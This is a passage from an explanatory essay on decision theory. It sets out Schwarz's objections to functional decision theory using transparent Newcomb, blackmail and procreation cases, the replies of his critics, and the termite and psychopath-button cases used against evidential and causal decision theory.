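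The transparent version also doesn't specify which choice the predictor forecasts, and FDT's recommendation depends on this. Schwarz describes FDT as telling the player to take only the right-hand box even if she can see that it is empty. In the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a full box. Her response to an empty box then has no effect on the forecast, so Fiona takes both boxes if the right-hand one is empty and leaves with $1,000. If the predictor instead forecast what she would do on seeing an empty box, Fiona would take only that box and leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theorists would take both boxes in either version.

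A commenter on Schwarz's post defended FDT by arguing that if the predictors are perfect, the situations in which FDT does worse are impossible, since a perfect blackmailer never approaches someone who would refuse. If the predictors make mistakes, those situations are possible but rare, so FDT still does better overall. Schwarz answered that he had always meant predictors who make mistakes. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to ask which theory gives better results in each problem, however the problem came about. He said he could not prove this was the right test.

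The other reply, from a forum user called dxu, is that you should not assume you are real. The blackmail story could equally describe a hypothetical you in the blackmailer's head, and if you refuse, you are probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He is right if the blackmailer only forms an opinion about him. If she ran a conscious simulation of him, he could not be so certain, but that would be a different case, like the version of Bomb with a simulated woman.

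Schwarz gives another case, in which FDT seems to do badly even on average. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks that his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 40, and never having existed 0. Let *p* be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended having no children. Then FDT recommends having children if 40 > 100(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is more than 60%. Causal decision theorists in his position stay childless and have a life worth 100.

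The commenter who had appealed to perfect predictors replied that if every ancestor was sure to choose as his son does, the story leads to an infinite regress and nobody in it could exist. If the match is only probable, the commenter argued, FDT still does better because it makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz could not see any statistical sense in which it does better. Among people who are alive, those who follow FDT are worse off. They are better off only if the average also includes people who were never born and counts each of them as a loss.

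Schwarz accepts that it is often useful to be someone who refuses blackmail, but he would build such an agent by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers will learn to avoid her. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants an agent that resists blackmail, but it doesn't help one whose agent has to care only about money.

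### Cases against the other theories

People on every side of the dispute use far-fetched cases. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, partly because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. They replace it with a stranger objection to EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter. Paying would now prove that the house has no termites, so according to EDT she should pay, although the money has no effect on termites. According to CDT and FDT, she should not pay.

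The philosopher Andy Egan proposed a counterexample to CDT in 2007, which Schwarz retells in a discussion of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In the example, you can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. You would like them dead, unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you are not, but you are also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that killing all psychopaths is worth 1 to you if you survive, that your own death would cost you 100, and that you give yourself a 0.1% chance of being a psychopath. Pressing the button will not make you one, so CDT uses that figure whether or not you press:

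CV(press) = 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899

Not pressing is worth 0, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. Now suppose you are 90% likely to be a psychopath given that you press. Under EDT, pressing is then worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.9, so EDT recommends not pressing. Most people who hear the story agree with EDT here, including many who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the calculation stops too early. As you become inclined to press, you gain evidence about whether you are a psychopath, and you should use it. Once you think there is more than about a 1% chance that you are one, pressing has a negative value under CDT too. But turning against pressing makes you more confident that you are sane, so pressing looks attractive again. You can stop deliberating only when the two acts seem equally good, which on these figures is when you think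 there is about a 1% chance that you will press. So CDT does not simply recommend pressing, but it doesn't firmly rule it out either, and many people think that a good theory would.

*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan judges CDT's advice by a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT uses to evaluate the acts. The article concedes that CDT can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as the agent has decided on them, but treats this as a problem about forming intentions. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* concludes that CDT needs no modification. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010), a critic of CDT, argues that Egan's cases don't refute it if Newcomb's problem hasn't already. None of these conclusions relies on the fact that the button in Egan's case doesn't exist.
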